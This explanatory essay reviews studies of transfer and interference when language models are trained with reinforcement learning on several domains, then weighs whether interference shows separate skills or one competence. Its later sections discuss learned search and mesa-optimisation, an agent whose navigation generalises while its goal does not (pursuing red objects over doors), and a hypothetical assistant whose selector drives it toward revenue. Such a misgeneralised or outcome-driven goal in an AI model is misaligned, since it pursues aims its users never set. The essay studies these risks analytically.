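An Atari agent starts from random weights, so it has to learn whatever its games have in common while those games interfere with each other. A language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining on a large amount of text, so it can already read a question, write a short program and work through an equation. All its tasks use text as input and output. Reinforcement learning then adjusts behaviour the model already produces some of the time. The reward usually comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether a program passes its tests. Researchers call a group of similar tasks, such as mathematics, code or logic puzzles, a domain.

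Most of the studies below use GRPO, which computes an answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the rewards of the model's other answers to the same prompt. It therefore has no critic, which is where Joshi and colleagues found conflict between robot tasks.

Papers in this field use "interference" for different kinds of results. If training on mathematics leaves a model no better at logic, the training has failed to transfer but has done no harm. If a model learns science and then loses some of that ability while training on mathematics, the harm comes from training in sequence. Joint training does harm only if a model trained on both domains at once ends up worse at one of them than a model trained on that domain alone.

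### Training on one domain and testing on another

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion weights, each on 5,000 problems from a different domain. They then tested every copy in all four domains. The logic problems are "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some speakers always lie and the others always tell the truth. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

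| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 36–42 | 8–11 | 20–22 | 2–3 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 19.6 | 30.3 | 5.9 |
| Science | 62.6 | 36.9 | 25.9 | 3.9 |
| Logic | 60.6 | 21.5 | 97.7 | 6.2 |
| Other puzzles | 58.4 | 29.2 | 32.9 | 29.0 |

Training on any of the domains greatly improved the model's mathematics, but only training on logic made it good at logic. Yang, Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had seen a lot of mathematics but few logic puzzles in pretraining, and that almost any reinforcement can bring out the mathematics it had learned. They did not test this explanation.

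Some of these gains may not reflect better reasoning. The science test, GPQA, offers four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, but the model started at about 10%. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, and training in any domain could have taught it to give one.

The same problem affects an earlier study of mathematics, code and puzzles, *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems raised its average puzzle score from 9.1% to 24.1% but lowered its average code score from 67.5% to 60.6%. Training on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, lowered the average code score to 29.6%.

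Each average combines two tests whose scores changed very differently. After training on ordinary mathematics problems, the model's score rose from 70.1% to 82.0% on the HumanEval programming problems but fell from 64.8% to 39.2% on another set, MBPP. A general loss of programming ability should have lowered both scores. Most of the gain on puzzles came from a test on which the model scored 0.3% before training. Training on code raised that score to 31.2%, almost as high as the 34.6% reached by training on similar puzzles, so the model had probably learned mainly to answer in the expected format.

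Li and colleagues also show that scores can depend heavily on the template, the standard text that surrounds each question. After training on knights and knaves puzzles, the model scored 51.8% on MBPP with the template used in training, down from its original 64.8%. With a different template it scored 64.4%, so on this test the training had hardly damaged its programming ability.

Mathematics training can also help with code. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 mathematics prompts, using PPO instead of GRPO. The model's score rose from 58.5% to 82.9% on HumanEval and from 44.1% to 61.1% on MBPP. A model trained on open-ended conversation, with a second model scoring the answers, reached 82.3% on HumanEval, so the improvement probably doesn't come from anything specific to mathematics.

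However, better formatting can't explain every gain. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors on a mathematics test and found that only 1.8% of the untrained model's attempts were badly formatted. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%, even when the model was trained only on conversation.

Training on other domains can transfer better than training on mathematics, which developers rely on heavily. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six domains using small models. Training on problems about tables improved accuracy on simulation problems by 14.6 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the same amount of training on mathematics.

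### When a habit from one game misleads in another

Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) extend these comparisons to visual tasks with *Gym-V*, a collection of 179 environments, including geometry problems, mazes and board games. They trained a model separately on each of six categories of single-answer tasks and tested it on all six. Of the 30 results on categories the model had not been trained on, 25 were better than the untrained model's and 5 were worse. Training on geometry caused three of the five losses, the largest of which was 3.4 points on puzzles.

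They also trained on four games that require many moves. The player must cross ice without falling into a hole in FrozenLake, merge numbered tiles in 2048, and push boxes onto targets in Sokoban. Scores are multiplied by 100 and can be negative.

| Trained on | FrozenLake | 2048 | Minesweeper | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| FrozenLake | 97.7 | −2.5 | 7.6 | 14.1 |
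| 2048 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Minesweeper | 45.3 | 1.2 | 42.4 | 15.1 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 31.8 |

The only loss is on 2048 after training on FrozenLake. Meng and colleagues suggest that training can teach a "default strategy" that suits one game and is wrong in another. In their account, FrozenLake teaches the model to make cautious local moves, but in 2048 every move rearranges the whole board. This explanation is plausible, and the behavior it describes resembles that of the game agent that kept pressing the space bar because that key had usually worked. But they don't report checking the model's moves for this habit, and a drop of 2.7 points in one game is not much evidence.

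A model with a misleading habit would be failing to recognise when a strategy applies. Training it on both games might fix this, as long as it can tell them apart, so the loss doesn't show that the two games interfere with each other in a jointly trained model.

### Training on several domains at once

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) gives the most detailed comparison of joint training with specialists. The study first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million example answers, then used GRPO to train one specialist for each of five domains and one model on a mixture of all five. It also distilled the specialists into a single model. The table gives percentage scores on one test from each domain.

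| Domain | Specialist | Joint training | Distilled specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 70.4 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench v5) | 65.0 | 63.2 | 63.3 |
| Science (GPQA) | 53.8 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 59.5 | 61.2 | 59.2 |
| Using tools (BFCL v3) | 59.1 | 60.7 | 61.4 |

The jointly trained model beat the relevant specialist on six of the nine tests in the study, with less training in each domain. Each specialist trained for 400 steps, and the joint model trained for 1,000 steps in total. If the mixture followed the sizes of the datasets, the joint model received about 250 steps' worth of training in mathematics, where it beat the specialist, and about 220 in coding. The smaller amount of coding may be why it fell slightly behind the specialist there.

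A small change in an average can hide larger gains and losses on individual tasks. *To Mix or To Merge* compares the mathematics specialist with the joint model on each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a competition for American school students, with 64 attempts per problem. According to the text, the joint model did better on 16 problems, worse on 11 and the same on 3, but the accompanying table shows 12 gains, 9 losses and 9 ties. Most of the total gain comes from three problems, including one on which the success rate rose from 42% to 91%. Without those three, the joint model would have been slightly behind. On another problem, its success rate fell from 81% to 58%. The DMLab levels also showed a small average gain made up of much larger gains and losses.

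Joint training may also harm abilities that the benchmarks don't test. In one experiment, the models read their own reasoning, without the final answer, and judged whether it was good enough to support a correct answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored an average of 83.3 on this task. The specialists scored between 77.0 and 91.1, and the joint model only 58.1. *To Mix or To Merge* treats this as a sign of interference between domains. But the joint model had trained for 1,000 steps, two and a half times as many as any specialist, and a specialist trained for that long might have declined as well.

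Other studies find small losses in some domains and gains in others:

- Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of mathematics, science and logic. It scored 80.4% on mathematics, against 82.8% for a specialist, and 40.0% against 38.3% on science. On logic it scored 95.4%. The paper gives the logic specialist's score as 88.1% in this comparison but 97.7% in the earlier one, without explaining the difference, so the sign of transfer for logic is uncertain.
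- Li and colleagues found that training on mathematics, code and puzzles together gave the best overall average (56.6%), but the puzzle average was 49.7%, compared with 62.0% for a puzzle specialist. Part of this loss may come from unequal practice. They used their mathematics settings for every mixture that included mathematics, which meant 12 passes through the data, whereas the puzzle specialist had 25.
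- Yin and colleagues replaced half of a model's mathematics prompts with conversation, using the same reward model for both. The score on a mathematics test stayed almost the same (78.6%, against 78.8%), while the win rate on a conversation benchmark rose from 34.3% to 54.0%.

In these studies, a jointly trained language model usually scores at most a few points below a specialist. On Atari, the gap was far larger, and joint training gave a median score less than a third of the specialists'. The difference may arise because pretraining has already taught the language model most of what its tasks share, or because reinforcement learning changes these models too little for the tasks to interfere with each other.

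### Training on one domain after another

The order of training domains can matter much more than the choice between joint and separate training. In the experiments by Yang, Wang and colleagues, a model trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test. After further training on mathematics, it scored 25.4%, about what guessing would give. A model trained on mathematics first and then science scored 40.8%.

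Earlier training can also make a later domain harder to learn. A model trained on science, then mathematics, then logic scored 63.8% on logic, compared with 88.1% for the specialist in the same set of tests. Since logic came last, the model can't have forgotten it through later training, so the first two stages must have left it worse at learning the third, as when a network loses plasticity. Training on the same three domains mixed together avoided the problem.

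Other results suggest that training in sequence is safe with reinforcement but not with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example answers. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* tested both methods on mathematics, science, code and logic, using two models already trained in reasoning. For the smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, the average changes in score relative to the starting model were as follows.

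| Training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist for each domain | +5.5 | +9.3 |
| All four domains mixed | +5.2 | +8.9 |
| One domain after another | −8.3 | +10.2 |

Training the larger model (7 billion parameters) on one domain after another also made it much worse with supervised fine-tuning (−11.7) and better with reinforcement learning (+7.5).

However, every sequence used the same order, with mathematics before science. Yang, Wang and colleagues found this order harmless and the reverse damaging. Forgetting also can't fully explain the bad result for supervised fine-tuning, because the smaller model scored 11% on logic, the final stage, compared with 31% before any training. The repeated fine-tuning seems to have damaged something more basic, perhaps the ability to finish an answer within the length limit.

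Yin and colleagues offer some independent support for the contrast. When they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions, its GPQA score fell from 43.4% to 10.1%, and even one of its mathematics scores fell by almost 6 points. Reinforcement learning on 5,000 mathematics problems left the GPQA score unchanged and raised the mathematics score by 8 points.

Reinforcement learning on one domain after another can also do harm. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a version of Qwen3-4B on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics average was 66.5% after the mathematics stage, 59.9% after question answering and 57.7% after creative writing. A mathematics specialist scored 66.8% and a model trained jointly on the four domains scored 64.8%, so sequential training lowered the mathematics score far more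 than joint training did.

Briefly training on mathematics again recovered the lost ability, raising the average to 66.0% and changing the other three by less than a point. This suggests that the later stages had disrupted access to a skill still mostly present in the network.

### Why gradients may interfere less under reinforcement

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* proposes a mathematical reason for the difference between the two methods. It uses the score of an answer, $S = \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$, which is the direction of change that would most quickly make the model more likely to write answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Supervised fine-tuning follows the score of the example answer. GRPO follows a weighted average of the scores of the model's own $G$ answers, where the weights are the advantages $A_k$:

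$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} A_k S_k$$

The derivation has four steps.

1. GRPO subtracts the group's average from every reward, so the advantages in a group add up to zero.
2. Each score can be written as the group's average score plus a remainder, $S_k = \bar S + \delta_k$. Because the advantages add up to zero, the average cancels out, and the gradient is $g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_k A_k \delta_k$.
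3. The average dot product of the gradients for tasks $i$ and $j$ therefore depends only on the remainders:

$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{k,l} A_{i,k} A_{j,l} \, (\delta_{i,k} \cdot \delta_{j,l})\right]$$

4. A dot product can't be larger than the product of the two lengths, and GRPO scales the advantages so that their squares average 1. If the squared length of task $i$'s remainders averages at most $V_i^2$, and likewise for task $j$, it follows that $|I_{ij}| \le V_i V_j$.

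In supervised fine-tuning nothing cancels, so the corresponding bound is $M_i M_j$, where $M_i^2$ is an upper bound on the average squared norm of the whole score.

For example, suppose a model writes two answers whose log-probabilities have gradients $(5, 1)$ and $(5, -1)$, and only the first is correct. The advantages are 1 and −1, so the GRPO gradient is $(0, 1)$, while supervised fine-tuning on the correct answer would follow $(5, 1)$. In a second task, the log-probability gradients are $(-4, 1)$ for the correct answer and $(-4, -1)$ for the wrong one. With supervised fine-tuning, the two tasks' gradients conflict strongly, with a dot product of −19. With GRPO, both gradients are $(0, 1)$ and their dot product is 1.

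The proof assumes that the advantages are standardised within each group, that the two tasks' prompts and answers are sampled independently, and that the averages have the stated limits. The evidence that $V$ is small comes from measurements rather than the proof. On 200 problems per task, the remainders had a length of about 0.01, while the scores in supervised fine-tuning had a length of about 7.

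Even when $V$ is small, the result is weak evidence about whether gradients conflict in the usual sense of having a negative cosine, because $V_i$ also limits the average length of task $i$'s gradient. Two short gradients have a small dot product even if they point in opposite directions. Short gradients also don't guarantee small steps, because optimisers such as Adam rescale them.

The cancellation in step 2 may also matter less than it appears to. If a model samples answers exactly according to its own probabilities, their expected average score is zero on any task. Subtracting the group's average should then remove very little, and with 16 answers per group, the remainders should be almost as long as the scores. The study reports remainders about a tenth as long as the scores. This may be partly because its sampling settings favoured likely answers, but the derivation doesn't explain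 the difference.

The main evidence that gradients from different tasks are nearly perpendicular is direct measurement. The total weight changes from reinforcement learning on different tasks had a cosine similarity of about 0.00001, compared with 0.1 or more for supervised fine-tuning. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* argues that independent random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular in a space with billions of dimensions. But sampling two tasks independently doesn't make their gradients unrelated, since both gradients depend on the same network.

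As a practical test, the study trained a specialist for each domain and added all their weight changes to the starting model. It reports that the combined model kept about 95% of the specialists' performance when they were trained with reinforcement and 66% when they were trained with supervised fine-tuning. Those percentages include what the model could already do before this training. Of the improvement alone, the combined reinforcement model kept 6.6 of 9.3 points in the smaller network and 3.3 of 6.5 in the larger one, so perpendicular weight changes can evidently still interfere.

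The weight changes from different domains were still fairly separable. Leaving out one domain's changes lowered the score in that domain by an average of 7.1 points and raised scores in the others by 0.6. Brief further training on 5% of the original data brought the combined model slightly above the specialists' average.

### Damage in a small part of the network

Ding and colleagues explain how training can do harm even when gradients are perpendicular. In their joint training run, the cosine between the full gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed near zero. Yet in the sequence of stages, training on question answering lowered the mathematics average by almost 7 points. The change in the mathematics loss when later training moves the weights by $\delta$ is

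$$\Delta L = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \bar H \, \delta,$$

where $g$ is the mathematics gradient before the move and $\bar H$ describes the average curvature of the loss along the way. If the model has just finished learning mathematics, $g$ is close to zero and so the first term is small in every direction. The second term can still be large. A move of 0.1 in a direction with curvature 100 raises the loss by 0.5, while the same move in a direction with curvature 1 raises it by only 0.005. The harm then depends on whether later training happens to move the weights in a sensitive direction.

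Ding and colleagues looked for where this happens by comparing models trained separately on each domain. The 10% of neurons that changed most overlapped little between domains, but the neurons most active in mathematics and question answering overlapped considerably (0.515 on a scale where 1 means identical sets). Training on one domain could therefore change neurons that another domain relies on, even though training on that other domain had hardly changed them.

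They then undid some of the changes from the question-answering stage, without further training. They chose neurons that were active in both domains, had changed a lot, and had moved in opposite directions for the two domains. Restoring 1.3% of the units recovered 20.4% of the lost mathematics accuracy, while restoring a random 1.3% slightly lowered mathematics accuracy. Restoring a wider selection of 9.8%, which included attention weights, recovered 57.4% of the loss and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points.

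This is stronger evidence than a measured cosine because Ding and colleagues changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. It is still limited, since each result comes from a single training run and more than two-fifths of the loss remained after the wider intervention. The curvature measurements also only partly fit the explanation. Just after the mathematics stage, curvature along the selected changes was 4.5 to 7.4 times as high as along random ones, but by the end of the question-answering stage it had become negative. Ding and colleagues did not measure the average curvature along the whole path, which the formula requires.

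It is also unclear how much the changes for different domains overlap. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the weights that changed for any two domains overlapped by 0.45 to 0.48, compared with 0.18 for random selections of a similar size. The changes also pointed in slightly similar directions. Ding and colleagues report average overlaps below 0.19 for the most changed neurons, but two random sets of 10% of neurons would overlap by only about 0.05, so even those domains may share more changed neurons than chance would predict.

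Small similarities between gradients can still be useful. Yang, Liu and colleagues built a training schedule that favours domains whose gradients align with those of other domains. Although all the cosines were small, the schedule improved average accuracy by up to 2.8 points over one based only on how much the model was currently learning from each domain.

### From small open models to the strongest ones

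All the language models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, and the training runs are short by the standards of a large developer. The mathematical points don't depend on model size. A group's average score always cancels out in GRPO, and perpendicular gradients can do harm wherever the loss is sharply curved. But the measured amounts of transfer and harm are much less likely to carry over to the strongest models of late 2026.

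Those models may have less interference because they have more capacity. Nauman and colleagues found that conflicts between robot tasks became less common as networks grew. Broader pretraining may also have covered domains that were new to a small model, such as logic puzzles. But developers probably train their strongest models on many more domains and for much longer, which gives the changes to their weights more opportunity to conflict. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* compares two model sizes and doesn't show interference shrinking with size. With mixed reinforcement, the model scored 0.4 points below the specialists at 1.5 billion weights and 0.9 points below them at 7 billion.

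Among larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were trained on several domains together, while the developers of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash trained specialists first and then combined them, according to *To Mix or To Merge*. The second approach may reflect a concern about interference, but it also lets developers adjust how much each specialist contributes. Measuring transfer requires specialists trained from the same starting model, so a finished model's scores alone can't show whether training on one domain hurt performance on another.

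## Does interference show separate skills or one competence?

Drexler argues mainly about what developers will find efficient to build. But the difficulty of transfer, which Drexler cites, also suggests an argument about what forms inside a network that developers train on many tasks anyway:

1. Tasks that a network learns together often harm one another, or at least fail to help.
2. If the network were learning a single competence, practice on each task would help with the others.
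3. Training on diverse tasks therefore produces a federation of skills.

Negative transfer has several causes, so this argument can only make its conclusion more probable. How much more depends on how often harm would appear in networks with a single competence. Suppose, to use invented figures, that harm would appear in 80% of networks with separate skills and 10% of networks with a single competence. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after seeing harm, give separate skills a probability of 89%. If harm would also appear in 60% of single-competence networks, that probability would be only 57%. The dispute is largely about whether the rate for single-competence networks is closer to 10% or 60%.

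### How widespread the harm is

The harm varies too much to be a fixed consequence of training on several tasks. It depends on how similar the tasks are, since all the exploration levels in DMLab-30 improved while most Atari games got worse. It also depends on normalisation, since PopArt nearly doubled the multitask agent's median score on Atari without changing the games. Some designs match their specialists only when the network is large, and pretrained language models usually score within a few points of specialists.

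Some harm remains after these corrections. Even with rescaled rewards and networks of equal size, Nauman and colleagues' specialist did far better than the shared agent in Bank Heist. Pu and colleagues' ordinary multitask network did worse than much smaller specialists. Results like these are better evidence for separate skills than IMPALA's poor Atari median, much of which is explained by reward scale.

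If training on one task fails to help with another, that is also evidence for separate skills, since a single competence is supposed to make tasks help one another. But a comparison may miss the help if each specialist has had enough practice to learn the competence alone. In Yu and colleagues' robot experiments, specialists eventually did as well as the multitask agent but needed millions more samples. Comparing them would have shown a lot of transfer earlier in training and none at the end.

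### When a single competence would not help

An agent that pursues a goal on a screen has to interpret the image, plan what to do and produce the right movements. Suppose it succeeds only if all three steps go well. A specialist that manages them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.95 succeeds about 51% of the time. Now suppose that training on many games improves planning to 0.9, because every game exercises the same planner, but reduces image interpretation to 0.5, because the games' images interfere with one another. The success rate falls to about 43%. A researcher who saw only the success rates would report negative transfer, although the agent had become much better at planning.

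Something like this may have happened with Gato, whose broad pretraining did not help with Boxing. The game's images look unlike the rest of Gato's data. A problem can also occur in the outputs, when two robots need incompatible movements to carry out the same plan.

Harm can also arise during optimisation, so it may show little about the trained network. Joshi and colleagues found conflicting gradients in the critic, which the agent discards after training. In *Policy Distillation*, a network that learned three Atari games by copying specialists played them better than a network of the same design that learned from reward, so the reward-trained network had enough capacity for all three.

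This objection removes interference as evidence for separate skills, but it doesn't provide evidence for a single competence. The copying network's weights could still contain three separate routines.

### Why unrelated tasks might favour learned search

The best-known argument that diverse training produces a single competence doesn't require tasks to help one another at first. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, support it with a small mathematical model in which an environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Training has a fixed $P$ bits of "optimisation power", and each bit halves the set of candidate policies.

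Training can spend this power on tuning rules of thumb for each kind of situation. It can also spend some of it on building a learned search procedure, which then contributes $x$ bits of its own whenever the agent acts. Building a procedure that strong costs $f(x)$. The rest of the power has to cover all $N$ kinds of situation, while the search procedure can concentrate on whichever one the agent is in. The best $x$ is therefore the one that maximises

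$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose $P$ is 100 and $f(x)$ is $x^2$. The formula then gives these results, in bits per situation:

| Kinds of situation | From tuned rules | From search | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.5 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

With two kinds of situation, search is hardly worth building. With 20, the best course is to spend everything on it.

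The model assumes that a rule tuned for one kind of situation is useless in another. If 20 situations fell into two families whose members could share rules, $N$ would effectively be 2 and search would again be barely worthwhile. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect search to be worthwhile when rules of thumb don't transfer, even though that lack of transfer looks like evidence for a federation of separate skills. A network trained on unrelated tasks hasn't necessarily learned to search, but if it has, its tasks may have helped one another little until it did.

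The weak point is Hubinger and colleagues' assumption that the cost of search, $f(x)$, doesn't depend on the number of situations, $N$. They reason that a search algorithm looks much the same in any environment, but concede that this can't be exactly right. In a video game, an agent can search only if it can predict what its actions will do, and 20 games with different rules need 20 sets of predictions. If the cost rises in proportion to $N$, say $f(x) = Nx^2/2$, the best amount of search is 1 bit however diverse the environment becomes. Diversity therefore favours search most clearly when the tasks share their rules of motion but differ in what the agent has to do, which is truer of DMLab-30 than of Atari.

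Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training tends to favour simple, compressed policies, and that a general search procedure can be much shorter than a list of the actions it would choose. For instance, a program that solves any maze can be shorter than a complete set of directions through one long maze. This makes network capacity harder to use as evidence. A network too small for 50 separate routines might perform badly, or the lack of room might lead it to learn one procedure that replaces them. Larger networks have room for separate routines but can also represent more kinds of search.

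A search algorithm may be hard to learn even when it would be useful, because gradient descent changes a network in small steps. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a large part of the algorithm might have to be in place before performance improves. Interference could make this worse if updates for one task keep disrupting the unfinished parts. The network might then keep using separate skills even though a better single mechanism would fit in its weights.

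### The mirror argument

Positive transfer is not enough to show that a network is learning something general about pursuing goals, because tasks can help one another by sharing vision, language or movement. When Szot and colleagues kept only the pretrained part of their agent that processes images, the agent recovered its full score on the Procgen games. NitroGen became better at combat and navigation in an unfamiliar game, even though it processes one frame at a time and can't plan far ahead. Galashov and colleagues improved learning with only a fixed list of action probabilities.

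Language models can also gain from learning to answer in the right format. In *Gym-V*, training on any one of four visual games raised the score on FrozenLake from nearly zero to at least 26. All four games require a long series of moves, so the model could have learned something about planning, but it could also have learned to state legal moves in the format the game accepts.

Some transfer is harder to explain this way. In Yang, Liu and colleagues' experiments, practice on tables improved a model's accuracy on simulation problems almost three times as much as the same amount of practice on mathematics did. If the model had only been learning to give usable answers, mathematics should have helped about as much. Tables and simulations both require keeping careful track of many values, so they probably share a fairly broad skill. That skill is still much narrower than a general ability to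 choose actions that achieve goals.

How transfer varies between tasks is more informative than whether it is positive or negative. A shared visual system should help most between tasks that look alike, while a shared planner should help most on tasks that need long plans, even if they look different, once the agent can interpret both. Most experiments so far vary appearance, rules and planning together. To separate them, researchers could train on several games with the same graphics, some of which need only quick reactions and others long plans, and see whether transfer occurs across all the games or mainly between those with similar planning demands.

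### From skills to goals

Even if researchers showed that a network has separate skills, those skills could all serve one goal. For example, an assistant might have separate routines for writing code, searching the web and sending email, and a small selector that runs whichever routine it predicts will bring in the most revenue. The routines might interfere badly with each other in training, and damage to one might leave the others intact, but the assistant as a whole would still act to increase revenue.

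The selector makes this a borderline case. If it compares predicted outcomes, it is a learned mechanism for choosing actions towards a goal, and the assistant has a single, limited competence on top of its separate skills. If it only recognises that an email has arrived and runs the email routine, the assistant has no such mechanism. Measuring interference between the routines couldn't distinguish these cases, because they differ in the selector, which may be a tiny part of the network.

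The reverse case is a single planner with no lasting goal. A satellite navigation system uses the same algorithm to find a route to any address, without favouring any. Hubinger and colleagues point out that Go, chess and shogi can all be played with one high-level strategy, tree search guided by rules of thumb. Such a planner could transfer very well between tasks and still have only the goal its user supplied.

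Skills and goals can therefore be combined in four ways:

| | One lasting goal | Goals that depend on the situation or the user |
|---|---|---|
| **One planner** | A learned search procedure with its own objective | A route planner |
| **Separate skills** | Narrow routines under an outcome-driven selector | A collection of independent services |

Most worries about unintended goals concern the left-hand column, but interference between skills is at best evidence about which row a system belongs in.

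Hubinger and colleagues focus mainly on the top left cell. They describe an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might navigate to the doors, or just as competently to the red objects. In the second case, its ability to navigate has generalised but its goal has not. They assume that a network which searches will have a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. Their paper made the argument well known, but it leaves the step from competence to goals as an open assumption.

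Drexler expects an outcome closer to the bottom right cell and treats competence and goals as separate questions. On this view, an AI could acquire human-like abilities by training in human-like environments without acquiring human-like goals, and a system made up of rational agents need not behave as one agent. These claims don't depend on interference. If transfer between tasks were easy, Drexler would lose one reason for expecting developers to build focused components, but the distinction between competence and goals would still hold. The assistant with the revenue-seeking selector is a problem for this view because its parts are all narrow, though Drexler lists the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study.

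Hubinger and colleagues also agree with Drexler in part. They suggest that learned search might be less likely if developers restrict AI systems to narrow tasks and build many individual services instead of one general system. They and Drexler seem to disagree about what happens if developers build broad systems.

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, allows for many goals in one network. It began as an account of people. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), gives the example of someone whose friend smiles at them. The smile is rewarding, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend. The result is a "shard", an influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts.

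*Shard Theory*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, extends the definition to artificial networks. When a computation that steers behaviour leads to reward, training strengthens the circuits behind it and makes similar inputs more likely to activate it again. An agent might then pursue keys in rooms with boxes and pursue doors in mazes, with no overall goal that covers both.

Different shards may share the same skills, though. *Shard Theory: is it true for humans?* retells another of Pope and Turner's examples, in which a baby who likes juice learns to grab the pouch, move around in search of it and model where it might be. Any other shard could use the same ability to move and to model a room. A network could therefore have a single planner and many context-dependent goals, and learning one task could help a lot with the others.

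Of these positions, only Drexler's draws on the difficulty of transfer. The case for learned search rests on diversity and compression, and shard theory rests on how reinforcement strengthens circuits. Ngo and colleagues rely on the expectation that models trained on many computer tasks will come to favour some outcomes across tasks. New measurements of interference would change most of these writers' views only slightly, and direct tests of goals and mechanisms should change them more.

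### New goals in a familiar world

One such test keeps perception fixed and changes the goal. Researchers could train an agent to reach many goals in one simulated building, then give it new goals there. They would compare it with at least two other agents that had the same amount of experience in the building. One would learn only to predict what it will see next, so it would learn to perceive the building without practising how to pursue goals. The other would practise a single goal. If the agent trained on many goals learned new ones much faster than both, shared perception couldn't explain its advantage.

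The new goals should require a different sequence of steps, such as moving a crate that blocks the door before fetching something behind it. If the goal is only to reach a new object, an agent that has learned to walk towards whatever object its instructions name will succeed without any planning.

Gato's switch from stacking red objects on blue ones to stacking blue on green comes fairly close, because the arm and the scene were familiar. But Gato beat a network with no earlier training, so its advantage could come from better vision or better control of the arm.

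The maze with red doors is a useful addition because it tests the agent's goal separately from its skill. If the agent fails to find any object after the colours change, its competence was tied to the training mazes. If it goes efficiently to the wrong object, it is still competent, and its choice shows something about what it was pursuing. Both outcomes would count as failures in a plain success rate.

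### Disabling parts of the network

Another test is to disable one component at a time and see which tasks suffer. Disabling a single shared planner should harm every task that needs planning, whereas disabling one of several separate skills should harm only a few tasks. Disabling shared vision would also harm every task, so researchers would have to check that the agent could still recognise objects. They could also compare two versions of each task, one that needs a plan and one that needs only an immediate reaction. Disabling a component that matters for planning should harm the first version much more.

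Two studies of language models include interventions of roughly this kind. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, leaving one domain's weight changes out of the combined model lowered that domain's score and slightly raised the others, as expected if the skills are separate. However, the intervention left the starting model intact, including whatever the domains shared from pretraining. The result shows that reinforcement learning added fairly separate adjustments, but these could all be adjustments to one shared mechanism.

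By contrast, Ding and colleagues found that restoring a few neurons active in both mathematics and question answering recovered part of the mathematical ability that training on question answering had damaged. Those shared neurons might belong to a general reasoning mechanism, or they might handle something as ordinary as reading numbers.

Neither study tested tasks that require an agent to act over many steps, so the results are better evidence about separate skills than about separate ways of pursuing goals.

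### Is goal-directedness consistent across tasks?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the pursuit of goals separately from skill. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". A weak model that does its best is fully goal-directed, and a strong one that doesn't bother is not. The measure compares three average scores:

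$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{score with full use of abilities} - \text{random score}}$$

The hard part is estimating what the model could have achieved. Everitt and colleagues do this by breaking a task into parts and testing each part alone. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, chosen from up to five. It can measure the blocks, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%, so it needs to measure each block several times. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. A simulation then picks two blocks using estimates with errors as large as the model's in that test. The average height of the resulting towers shows what the model could do if it took as much care in the full task.

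Suppose towers of random blocks average 15 cm, the simulation averages 17 cm and the model's own towers average 16.2 cm. The model's goal-directedness is 1.2/2, or 0.6.

Three further tasks followed the same plan. In one, the model divided blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with blocks of unknown height. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each number of blocks.

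Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model measured blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it did not take them and built a poor tower.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. With the exception of some Gemini models, the order was also similar on two other measures: how many measurements a model took when measuring was its only task, and how willing it was to rebuild a tower that kept falling down. Rankings by ordinary performance were different. Everitt and colleagues conclude that goal-directedness is probably an intrinsic property of a model and somewhat independent of the task.

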